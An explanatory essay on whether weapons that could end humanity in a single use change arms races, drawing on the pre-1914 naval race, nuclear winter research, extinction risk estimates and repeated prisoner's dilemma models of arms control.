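# Do weapons that could end humanity in one use change how arms races work?

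## What is an arms race, and what would make one weapon use irreversible?

An arms race is a competition in which rivals, usually states, build up or improve weapons in response to one another. States have competed this way for centuries, over fortresses, siege guns, battleships and missiles, and some of these races ended in war. Even the worst of these wars left survivors, who could learn from them and often began arming again. Nuclear weapons raised the possibility of a war with no survivors. Strategists have argued since 1945 about whether that possibility changes how rivals behave or only how much they stand to lose.

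*Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016), a history of arms races since the nineteenth century, gives most prominence to a 1958 definition by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He called an arms race "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The increase can be in numbers or in quality. The scholars Barry Buzan and Eric Herring use "maintenance" for routine upkeep, such as replacing worn-out rifles on schedule. They reserve "arms race" for rivals making an all-out or nearly all-out effort, though nobody has established the level of spending at which maintenance becomes a race. The sporting metaphor is misleading because governments, unlike runners, do not know where the finish line is.

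Historians disagree about what keeps an arms race going. Some point to technology, because each advance in guns or engines creates an opportunity that no government dares leave to its enemies. Others look inside the state, at arms manufacturers, ambitious admirals and politicians who gain from a foreign threat. The most common explanation is action and reaction, in which one country arms because another has, and the other then responds. All three explanations can apply to the same race, but it matters which one dominates. Fear of a terrible outcome might well restrain a government that is watching its rival, but it will probably do much less to restrain shipbuilders who want another contract.

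### The security dilemma

Two governments that want only to be safe can still get trapped in an arms race, because each reacts to what the other builds. Suppose one of them builds warships to protect its coast. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the ships are for defence, because ships that can guard one coast can usually attack another. So the neighbour builds warships too. The first government knows that its own motives were innocent, so it takes the new ships as proof of hostility and orders more. Both have spent a great deal of money, and neither is safer.

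The scholar John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. When a state takes steps to make itself safer, other states feel less safe, and their response undoes the gain. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending, because a government that waits to learn its rival's intentions may learn them too late. When defence is easy and other states can recognise it as defence, as with a fortress, two cautious states can both be secure.

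Not every arms race is a security dilemma, though. Sometimes one side does intend to take something from the other, and the other side is right to be alarmed. Many races are driven by both fear and ambition, and the people involved cannot tell how much of each there is.

### The battleship race before 1914

The competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War was a mixture of this kind. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Navy Office in Berlin, used the Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900 to commit Germany to a fleet with two capital ships (the largest and most heavily armed warships) for every three of Britain's. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an entry in the war encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Tirpitz meant the fleet to deter Britain and give Germany leverage. He expected it to have a real fighting chance in the North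 Sea, so that Britain would prefer to accept Germany as an equal world power. The stakes looked different in London because, by 1900, food from overseas supplied 58% of the calories the British ate, so a government that lost control of the sea could lose a war through hunger.

Until about 1906 the British worried more about France and Russia. That year the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*. According to 1914-1918-online's *arms race prior to 1914 armament policy*, the ship displaced nearly 18,000 tons, against 12,000 for the best earlier battleships, reached 21 knots against 18, and carried ten 12-inch guns against four. It made every older battleship out of date, including Britain's own. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, thought this was worthwhile because British yards could replace ships faster than anyone else's.

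Germany responded the same year with a bill for three large ships a year, and in 1908 it raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. In 1909, after a public panic and the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the British government decided to build four at once and four more if needed. It later ordered all eight.

Each side also feared what the other was hiding. Britain's naval attaché in Berlin warned in the autumn of 1908 that the Germans had begun one more battleship than planned. In fact, a shipyard in Danzig had asked for its next contract early to avoid laying off workers. German leaders dreaded a surprise attack on their fleet in harbour, like the British attack on Copenhagen in 1807. They had some reason to, since a junior British minister said publicly that in a war the Royal Navy "would get its blow in first", and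 German commanders complained that their crews, mostly short-service conscripts, were ready to fight for only four months of the year.

The historian Matthew Seligmann, in a chapter for Mahnken and colleagues, describes how Britain and Germany paid for their naval race. *Dreadnought* cost about £1.8 million, and the battleship *Queen Elizabeth*, eight years later, cost about £3 million. Between 1905 and 1914 the German naval budget rose by 105%, while Britain's rose by 32% over almost the same period. Britain could afford the expense, partly through new taxes. The German government could not levy a national tax on wealth until 1913, and had to borrow for half of its new dreadnoughts while also maintaining a very large army.

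Britain and Germany tried to negotiate but could not agree. In 1909, German negotiators offered to build more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in a war on the continent. The British wanted the slowdown first and refused to make a promise that might let Germany defeat France and Russia. A last serious attempt failed on the same point in 1912. By then Germany was already losing the naval race. After 1912 it gave priority to its army, and the number of capital ships it began each year fell from four to two. When war came in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (faster, more lightly armoured ships with similar guns) in service or under construction, and Germany had 26.

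Historians still dispute whether the race caused the war. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the naval race, it did not cause the decision for war in 1914, though it damaged relations and left less room for diplomacy. In 1914-1918-online's wider survey, the race is described as a direct factor in Britain's entry. Seligmann writes that Tirpitz argued for peace as long as he believed the plan would work, because he needed twenty years without war to finish building. Once the race was lost, he changed his mind, and in October 1913 he said that a great nation did better to fight and "perhaps to go down instead of ingloriously renouncing the future".

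Germany lost the First World War, which caused nearly 40 million casualties. The battle fleets fought one major engagement, at Jutland in 1916, and it settled nothing. Germany also lost its monarchy and its fleet, whose crews sank most of the ships at Scapa Flow in 1919. Britain sold *Dreadnought* for scrap in 1921. Yet both countries still had most of their people, cities and industry, and they could change their policies. Treaties signed in Washington in 1921 and 1922 contained, for a while, a new battleship race between the United States and Japan. The League of Nations tried to negotiate broader arms reductions from 1926 to 1935 and failed. German naval planners had seen that submarines endangered Britain far more than battleships did, so they prepared to attack shipping in the next war. During the Cold War, 1914-1918-online notes, the battleship race served a worried public as an example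 of how arms races work. All of this learning, whether wise or disastrous, depended on there being survivors.

### Deterrence and stability

Tirpitz wanted a fleet that would deter, and the theory of nuclear weapons rests on the same idea. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a cost greater than its expected gain: a government that promises to bomb an invader's cities hopes that the invader will do the sum and stay at home. The sum has probabilities in it. A rational attacker holds back if

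(probability of retaliation × cost of retaliation) > (probability that the attack succeeds × gain from success).

An attacker who sees a 50% chance of winning a province worth 100 units has an expected gain of 50 units. Threatening a loss of 1,000 units, twenty times that gain, will deter the attacker only if they put the chance of retaliation above 5%. Even a threat this large can therefore fail if its credibility, the degree to which the opponent believes the threatener would carry it out, is too low.

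Retaliation also has to be physically possible after the attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack, and a state can get it by putting missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find. Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each side has a second-strike capability against the other. In 1955, science advisers to the American government predicted that the United States and the Soviet Union would reach this condition by the mid-1960s, when each would have enough large bombs, and enough means of delivering them, that neither could gain a winning advantage.

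Strategists use "stability" in two senses. Crisis stability means there is no strong incentive to strike first during a confrontation. American planners feared in the early 1950s that they lacked it, because their bombers were packed onto a few airfields and might never take off if the Soviet Union attacked first. Arms-race stability means there is no strong incentive to build more or better weapons in peacetime. For example, a government that is sure its submarines would survive any attack has no pressing reason to buy another hundred missiles.

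The risk of war in a crisis and the pace of an arms race both depend largely on whether anyone could gain by shooting first. Fear of a first strike affects decisions made within minutes or days in a crisis, and budgets that take years in peacetime. Before the First World War, German admirals feared a surprise British attack like the one on Copenhagen in 1807. Their fleet looked vulnerable in its harbours, which also gave them a standing reason to spend more on it.

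### Three levels of harm

None of these definitions fixes how bad the war would be, and a great deal turns on that.

Germany suffered a national defeat in 1918. At its worst, such a defeat can destroy a whole society, as when Rome destroyed Carthage, which it had earlier had to out-build at sea. The Carthaginians had no chance to try again, but the rest of the world did and could read about what had happened to them.

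A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity but leaves survivors who could recover. The First World War fell far short of this because its casualties, including the wounded, were roughly 2% of the people then alive.

An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects, for example by leaving survivors who can never rebuild.

These levels differ in whether humanity could recover as well as in how many people die, although for many purposes it does no harm to compare them by deaths alone. A war that killed nine people in ten would be by far the worst event in history, but it would leave about 800 million people, roughly as many as lived on Earth in the middle of the eighteenth century. If they could still farm and organise themselves, their descendants might again have cities, universities and arms control treaties. Killing the last tenth as well would raise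 the number of deaths by only a ninth, but it would end every later chance to recover or to do better.

A one-shot catastrophe is an existential catastrophe caused by a single use or exchange of weapons, after which there is no later round. Whether any real arsenal could cause one is a hard factual question. Thousands of warheads fired over one afternoon would count as a single exchange. The two atomic bombs that American aircraft dropped on Japan in 1945 were terrible, but they were not a one-shot catastrophe because the world went on. "One-shot" describes the use of the weapons, not their buildup, which may last decades. During that time, rivals can test, spy, bluff, negotiate and scrap weapons. In that respect the buildup resembles a repeated game, a model in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can reward or punish past conduct. But rivals cannot learn from the final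 use and choose differently next time.

A weapon that could end humanity in one use may make governments more careful, but the battleship race between Britain and Germany gives some reason for doubt. Both countries knew that a war between them would be ruinous, yet they kept building, and the race slowed when Germany ran short of money. One question is therefore whether rivals race differently when a war would kill everyone, including the winner and the bystanders, or whether fear, ambition and arms-industry politics still drive them in much the same way.

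Another question is whether deterrence works differently. Ending the world is the greatest harm anyone can threaten, but it would also fall on whoever carried out the threat, which gives an opponent a reason not to believe it. The inequality above includes both the harm and the opponent's belief in the threat.

The last question is how much depends on a single decision, such as a leader's order or an officer's reading of a radar screen, when a mistake could kill everyone. Tirpitz could talk of a nation going down with honour because he assumed that somebody would be left to honour it.

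## Could any weapon end humanity in a single use?

Nobody has shown that any existing weapon could end humanity in a single use. The American and Russian nuclear arsenals come closest. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), the world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s, and the two countries hold nearly nine-tenths of them. They could not kill everyone directly. In one model of an all-out war between the major powers, 4,400 warheads explode in seven countries and kill 360 million people, roughly one in twenty of those alive. Most of the survivors would be far from any target, and whether humanity died out would depend on what happened to them over the next few years.

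### From burning cities to failed harvests

The greatest danger to these survivors is probably nuclear winter, the severe cooling that would follow if fires from a nuclear war lifted enough soot into the upper atmosphere. Several steps would have to occur for this to happen.

The heat from a nuclear explosion over a city sets things alight kilometres away. The blast wave then blows out some of the flames but also smashes buildings and starts new fires. If the city holds enough fuel and the weather is right, the separate fires merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from every side and burns nearly everything inside it. Hiroshima burned this way in 1945, and so did Hamburg and Dresden after conventional bombing. The Hiroshima fire released perhaps ten times as much energy as the bomb.

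The smoke then has to reach the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Below that, rain usually removes soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot there can stay for years and spread around the world. Sunlight also warms the dark particles, which lifts them higher. Scientists observed this on a small scale when forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 put smoke into the stratosphere. The smoke contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, but it travelled around the world and lasted for months.

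Enough soot overhead cools the land within weeks and the oceans more slowly, and reduces rainfall. The climate scientist Joshua Coupe described to Eos, an earth science magazine, a simulated war between the United States and Russia that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The temperature falls by nearly 10°C within two or three years, sunlight at the surface by about 75% and rainfall by about 58%. During the last ice age, the world was about 5°C colder than today. Crops would freeze or fail to ripen across much of the Northern Hemisphere, and survivors of the war would begin to starve.

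### How many people might starve

The scientists who first described nuclear winter, in 1983, based their work on Cold War arsenals. Their standard case was a war of 5,000 megatons, more than 300,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025). A group of biologists wrote at the time that they could not exclude human extinction. Larger studies later in the decade predicted less extreme cold, but still a global catastrophe. These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because many early modellers assumed that tens of thousands of large warheads would explode, more than exist today.

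The best-known modern estimates come from a 2022 study, in which climate, crop and fishery modellers calculated how much food each country would have left after a nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins quote its estimates of more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The results depend heavily on the amount of soot.

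| War | Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Major powers | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

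The last column shows how many people would have nothing to eat if everyone else got just enough to live on. The modellers assumed that countries stop exporting food and that people eat half the grain that now goes to livestock. They used the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion.

Estimates of how many people would starve depend as much on assumptions about how people would behave as on the amount of soot. A war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot could starve two and a half billion people, or almost nobody if countries shared all their food equally, wasted none of it and gave people all the crops that now feed animals. With 150 million tonnes, the main crops would yield about 90% fewer calories, and no amount of sharing would keep everyone alive. Around a billion people might still survive, with the best chances in Australia and New Zealand.

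### How much soot would rise high enough?

The famine modellers began with an assumed amount of soot in the stratosphere, and some scientists think they assumed far too much. The amount is the product of several quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne of burned fuel × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere.

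Nobody knows these quantities well for a modern city. Suppose the best estimate of the total is 5 million tonnes, and each of the five quantities could be twice or half the modeller's estimate. The total could then be anywhere from about 160,000 tonnes, if all five were low, to 160 million, if all five were high. In practice some of the errors would cancel out, but competent modellers can still reach very different totals.

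In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated how soot would rise from the fireball in the smallest war in the table, in which India and Pakistan explode a hundred 15-kiloton weapons. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the usual 5 million. But the vast majority of it never rose above about 12 kilometres, so the weather soon removed it, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead put 5 million tonnes of soot straight into the air between 9 and 13 kilometres up, they got much the same climate effects as earlier modellers. So the two sides roughly agree about what soot does once it is high enough, but disagree about whether it gets there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India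 and Pakistan* (2020), which compares their work, attributes this disagreement to how each side treats the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, showed that the climate effects depend heavily on how much fuel burns per square metre. When their simulated fires burned 10 kilograms per square metre, the soot soon left the air and the global climate did not change. When a hundred fires burned 160 kilograms per square metre at once, like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The soot reduced sunlight for about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier simulations.

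Moisture may also affect how high the smoke rises. Water vapour condenses in a rising plume and gives off heat, which pushes the plume higher, as in a thunderstorm. The Los Alamos team left this effect out. Two atmospheric physicists compared dry and moist plumes in 2022 and found that the dry ones had at most half the extra warmth they needed to reach the stratosphere, while the moist ones reached it. The Los Alamos team had answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that the towering, moist clouds above some wildfires are exceptional and may be a poor guide to burning cities.

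Ross points out that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found a severe risk of nuclear winter, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. The best-known quarrel was between the astronomer Carl Sagan, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, and Edward Teller of Livermore, who called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their judgement. Ross may well be right, but many of the laboratories' critics wanted fewer nuclear weapons, which is also a motive. The Livermore result of 2020 also fits the pattern badly, since weapons scientists there found that some city fires would cool the planet.

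### What the National Academies concluded

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, June 2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, divides the problem into six steps: how countries use the weapons, what burns, where the smoke goes, how the climate responds, what happens to ecosystems, and how societies cope. It finds the largest uncertainties in the fires and their emissions, and in ecosystems and human behaviour. By contrast, it calls scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust". Uncertainty also builds up from one step to the next.

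The committee did no modelling of its own and was not asked to study radioactive fallout. It did not estimate deaths for any war, and it neither endorsed nor rejected the idea of nuclear winter. It suggested that future modellers study four wars, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest involves fewer than half as many warheads as the worst case in the famine study, partly because the committee thought a country would probably fire only about half its arsenal. It also asked American agencies to run different models on the same cases, as climate scientists do for global warming, to find out why their results differ.

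Researchers at the University of Exeter simulated a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia (*Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, 2026). In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the effects lasted about six years. The researchers also found that about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material carried by soot could come down in the Southern Hemisphere. These effects would be terrible, but they would fall far short of human extinction.

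The next large assessment will come from the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The 21-member panel is due to report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The UN last did a broad study of this kind in 1988, according to its *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

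### Would anyone be left?

Scouras (2019), an analyst at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that a nuclear war could kill billions of people and set civilisation back by centuries, but could not end humanity. Much of the argument is a history of earlier fears. In 1942 some of the physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, until their calculations showed that this was virtually impossible. In the 1950s people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, as in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, but scientists later learned that fallout affects a limited area for a limited time. The next fear was damage to the ozone layer, followed by nuclear winter. Scouras suspects that some scientists and campaigners played up the risk of extinction because they thought it would be more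 persuasive than the horror of nuclear war alone. Few scientists now seem to think nuclear winter could kill everyone, and Scouras sees "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth".

I would not lean too hard on the history, because one of the old fears has partly come back.

Simulations cited in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) suggest that 150 million tonnes of soot could destroy about 75% of the world's ozone at the worst point. Thick soot would shade the ground at first, but as it cleared, more ultraviolet light would reach the surface. That would harm people and ecosystems already struggling, though nobody has shown that it would wipe them out.

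Geography is a better reason to agree with Scouras. Nearly all the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions would cope with global disasters, suggests that the Southern Hemisphere might fare better and that many remote islands are unlikely targets. Humanity would die out only if every group of survivors did, including those in countries such as New Zealand that grow far more food than their people eat.

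The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago offers a rough comparison. *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary* tested soot loads from 500 million to 2,600 million tonnes, at least three times the worst nuclear case. The simulations produced 6 to 9°C of cooling on land at the low end and up to 18°C at the high end. About three-quarters of known species died out, but some small mammals survived, including our ancestors. Coupe's model gives more cooling than the low-end result with less than a third of the soot, so the climate models may be less settled than the National Academies' phrase suggests.

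Some people accept that a nuclear war would leave survivors but doubt that they would ever recover, which would still make the war an existential catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they warn that it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats, such as a pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* describes how even a limited exchange could cause failures of food, water, power and government far from the fighting. But to be an existential catastrophe, the collapse would have to be permanent. Survivors would have books, tools, seeds and scrap metal that the first farmers lacked, although they would find less coal and oil near the surface. No global industrial society has ever collapsed, so there is little evidence either way.

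Another objection to Scouras is that the science could be wrong. Physicists correctly calculated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but in 1954 American weapon designers expected about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had overlooked a nuclear reaction. Suppose someone is 99% sure that Scouras is right, and thinks that if Scouras is wrong, an all-out war has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction in such a war is then 0.1%, all of it from the possibility that Scouras is wrong. Brian Toon, who also co-wrote the 1983 work, takes the wide range of estimates seriously. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's notice for a lecture at Stanford, gives a possible death toll ranging from nobody to everyone on Earth. The possibility of error makes it hard to say that the risk is zero, but it does not show that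 the risk is large.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, debated and estimated various risks up to 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of extinction by nuclear war. The median nuclear expert gave 8% and 0.55%. Very roughly, these figures imply that superforecasters expected one nuclear catastrophe in fifty to end in extinction, and experts one in fifteen, so both groups thought humanity would very likely survive one. However, nobody has a track record at predicting extinction.

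### Weapons built to kill everyone

Existing arsenals are meant to destroy particular countries, but someone could in principle design a weapon to do worse. In a 1950 radio discussion, the physicist Leo Szilard warned that a country could add cobalt to hydrogen bombs and produce enough radioactive dust to kill everyone on Earth. He wanted to show where the arms race might lead, not to propose building such a weapon. James Arnold, a chemist who checked the idea later that year, could not dismiss it but doubted that the dust would spread evenly enough to reach everybody. Scouras's point about the limits of ordinary fallout does not fully apply to Szilard's weapon, which would be designed to produce as much fallout as possible. As far as anyone knows, no country has built a cobalt bomb for this purpose.

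Engineered pandemics worry many researchers more, because a disease spreads by itself and a single release might be enough. Expert opinion varies enormously. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century, and two other researchers who call the chance of full extinction from a biological weapon "extremely low". To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill or sterilise almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it more plausible that one or more diseases would wipe out a population already weakened by something else.

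Mirror bacteria, a newer concern, would be synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Nobody has made one. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. They argued that the bacteria would probably escape both the immune systems of people, animals and plants and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The bacteria could then spread and kill very widely. If the biologists are right, mirror bacteria are closer to a weapon that could end humanity in a single use than anything in today's arsenals, and a country that released them could not protect itself. The group thought that making one was at least a decade away.

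### What leaders believe

Scientists know that a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within days, and they have good reason to fear that it could starve billions more. They know of no way that existing weapons would kill everyone. But deterrence depends on what leaders believe. Leaders may fear a weapon that they wrongly think could end humanity, and a real danger will not restrain them if they dismiss it.

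Some leaders seem to have taken nuclear winter seriously. Ronald Reagan mentioned scientists' warnings about it in a 1985 interview, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that their models had encouraged the Soviet Union to pursue disarmament. Both had many other reasons to avoid a nuclear war, so it is hard to tell how much difference the science made.

The public often gets a vaguer account than the research gives. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reported on a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, whose 37 experts ranked these two dangers highest among 17 threats to health. The article's first sentence describes them ending "humanity as we know it", which a war could do while leaving billions of people alive. A president who reads only the headline will get a different idea of nuclear war from one who reads the National Academies'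 work.

Rivals may also disagree about the science. Sagan argued that soot from the victim's cities could ruin the attacking country even if its first strike succeeded, an outcome scientists now call "self-assured destruction". This prospect can restrain only an attacker who accepts the science. According to Ross, the Los Alamos climate scientist Manvendra Dubey raised a similar worry with the National Academies committee in 2023, remarking that the United States was open-minded and "science-driven" but other nations were not.

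## What changes when a contest cannot be repeated?

Rivals who expect to meet again can punish a broken promise, reward a kept one and drop a policy that has failed. In the First World War, for example, Britain lost many merchant ships to German submarines before it began sending them in escorted convoys in 1917. When war returned in 1939, it used convoys almost from the start. A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to apply its lessons, but the arms race leading up to it can last for decades.

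### How repetition supports cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of two parties who would both gain from an agreement but are each tempted to break it. Suppose two governments have agreed to limit their missiles. The table shows what one of them gets in a year, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival keeps to the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the limit** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
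| **Break the limit** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. A government scores more that year by breaking the limit, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. If the governments face this choice only once, both will break the limit and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

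Governments set their defence budgets every year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes military spending by rivals as a case that fits a repeated version of the game better than a single round. When the game repeats, each side can respond next year to what the other did this year. A government's record of keeping its word also makes its next promise easier to believe.

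The harshest answer to cheating is a strategy called grim trigger: keep to the limit as long as everyone else has, and after any breach, break it every year for ever. Whether this threat works depends on how much a government cares about the future. Its discount factor, d, is the value it puts today on one unit of payoff a year from now. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, compares the courses open to a player whose rival has adopted grim trigger:

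keep to the limit: R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

break it now: T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP / (1 − d)

Keeping to the limit is at least as good as breaking it when

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, so a government that values next year at 60% of this year will keep the agreement, but at 40% it will cheat. Milder threats deter only more patient governments. If the rival will retaliate for two years and then forgive, d has to be at least 0.62, and with these payoffs a single year of retaliation is never enough.

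Under grim trigger, one false report of a hidden missile would end cooperation for good. Tit for tat, which copies whatever the rival did last time, is more forgiving. But if both sides use it and each occasionally makes a mistake, they fall into long chains of retaliation and average only 2.25 a year, no better than if they had chosen at random. The usual remedy is to forgive some breaches, which is possible only if there is a later round. With these payoffs, a player can overlook about a quarter of the other's breaches without inviting exploitation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

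A known final round causes a different problem. Nobody can punish cheating in the last year, so both sides cheat then. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. In experiments, though, 10 to 20% of people still cooperate in a final round that they know is final, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). When a catastrophe might come in any year, neither side knows which round is the last. The game has some probability of continuing each year, and that probability works mathematically like a discount factor. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 that sees a 10% chance of the end every year should act as if its discount factor were 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9).

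Repetition has produced less disarmed peace in practice than in the model. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, point out that states deal with one another repeatedly, yet have mostly gone through cycles of peace, arms races and war. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, offers one explanation. Governments have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and they usually disagree. Caring about the future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also makes good terms worth more, so each side has more reason to hold out for them. Britain and Germany got stuck in this way between 1909 and 1912, and never reached a naval agreement to enforce.

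### Building weapons and using them

The table above describes building weapons. Using them is a different game, but people who call a nuclear contest "one-shot" (game theorists' term for a game played once) often confuse the two. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay about old and new arms races, uses simple numbers to distinguish them. In the building game, a nuclear arsenal costs 1, and a country that alone has an arsenal can take 2 from its rival. In the using game, both countries already have arsenals and can retaliate after an attack, but striking first slightly weakens the other side's retaliation.

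| What the two countries do | Payoff from building | Payoff from using |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| This country acts, the rival holds back | 1 | −2 |
| Both act | −1 | −4 |
| This country holds back, the rival acts | −2 | −5 |

The building game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by building, no matter what its rival does, and only the threat of retaliation in later years can stop it from building. With these numbers, the threshold for grim trigger is again 0.5.

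The using game is a stag hunt. A country that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, because 0 is better than −2. A country that expects an attack does slightly better by striking. Both sides holding back and both sides striking are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Peace depends on each side being confident that the other is not about to attack, rather than on the threat of punishment in a later round.

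If any use of the weapons would kill everyone, every outcome that includes a strike is equally bad, and no country can gain by striking, even if it expects an attack. A reader of the essay suggested this version of the game and called it "Doomsday". A country might still strike by accident or in the false belief that some people would survive, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

Only using the weapons is a "one-shot" game. The United States and the Soviet Union competed to build them for more than four decades, and each could answer the other's new missile with one of its own. They could also cooperate on one issue at a time. Fearon mentions spy satellites as an example. Each side could leave the other's satellites alone, understanding that if it shot them down, it would lose its own.

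With some technologies, it is hard to separate building from using. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), counts the first atomic test, in 1945, as the first existential risk that people created, because some of those involved had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The test was a step in building a weapon, but it would have killed everyone if that worry had been right. An engineered organism could likewise escape from the laboratory developing it. The writer Hunter Ash argues that, in the view of people who fear advanced AI, making it and "firing" it are the same action. If so, rivals would have no safe stockpile to bargain over, though they could still watch and respond to each other's progress in the years before anyone finished.

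### When cheating raises the risk

The building game and the using game are connected because each year's building can change the chance that the weapons end both. Whether the prospect of extinction helps or hurts cooperation depends largely on where the risk comes from. The payoffs in the first table show why. Suppose extinction is worth 0 in every later round, which is less than the 1 a year that each side gets when both cheat.

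Two governments with a discount factor of 0.55 will cooperate if there is no risk of extinction, because keeping the agreement is worth 6.67 to each of them and cheating is worth 6.22. But suppose every round carries a 20% risk of extinction whatever they do, perhaps because a third country might start a war. Their effective discount factor falls to 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, which is below the threshold of 0.5. Cooperation is now worth 5.36 and cheating 5.79, so they cheat. The risk lowers the value of future rounds but not the 5 that a government gets immediately by cheating.

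Next take governments with a discount factor of 0.45, too impatient to cooperate in the ordinary game, where keeping the agreement is worth 5.45 and cheating 5.82. This time there is no risk while both cooperate, but once anyone cheats, every round ends with a 50% chance of extinction. The value of cooperating is still 5.45. The cheat collects 5 in the first round and then has an effective discount factor of only 0.225, so cheating is worth

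5 + 0.225 / (1 − 0.225) = 5.29.

The governments now cooperate, and the threshold has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.43. But if the danger began one round after the cheating, cheating would be worth 5.58, again more than cooperating.

Risks of 20% and 50% a round make the arithmetic easy to follow, but most people would put the yearly risk of extinction far lower. Smaller risks have much less effect. Governments with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep cooperating unless the outside risk rose above 47% a round. If cheating created a 1% risk of extinction, the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation would fall only from 0.5 to 0.498.

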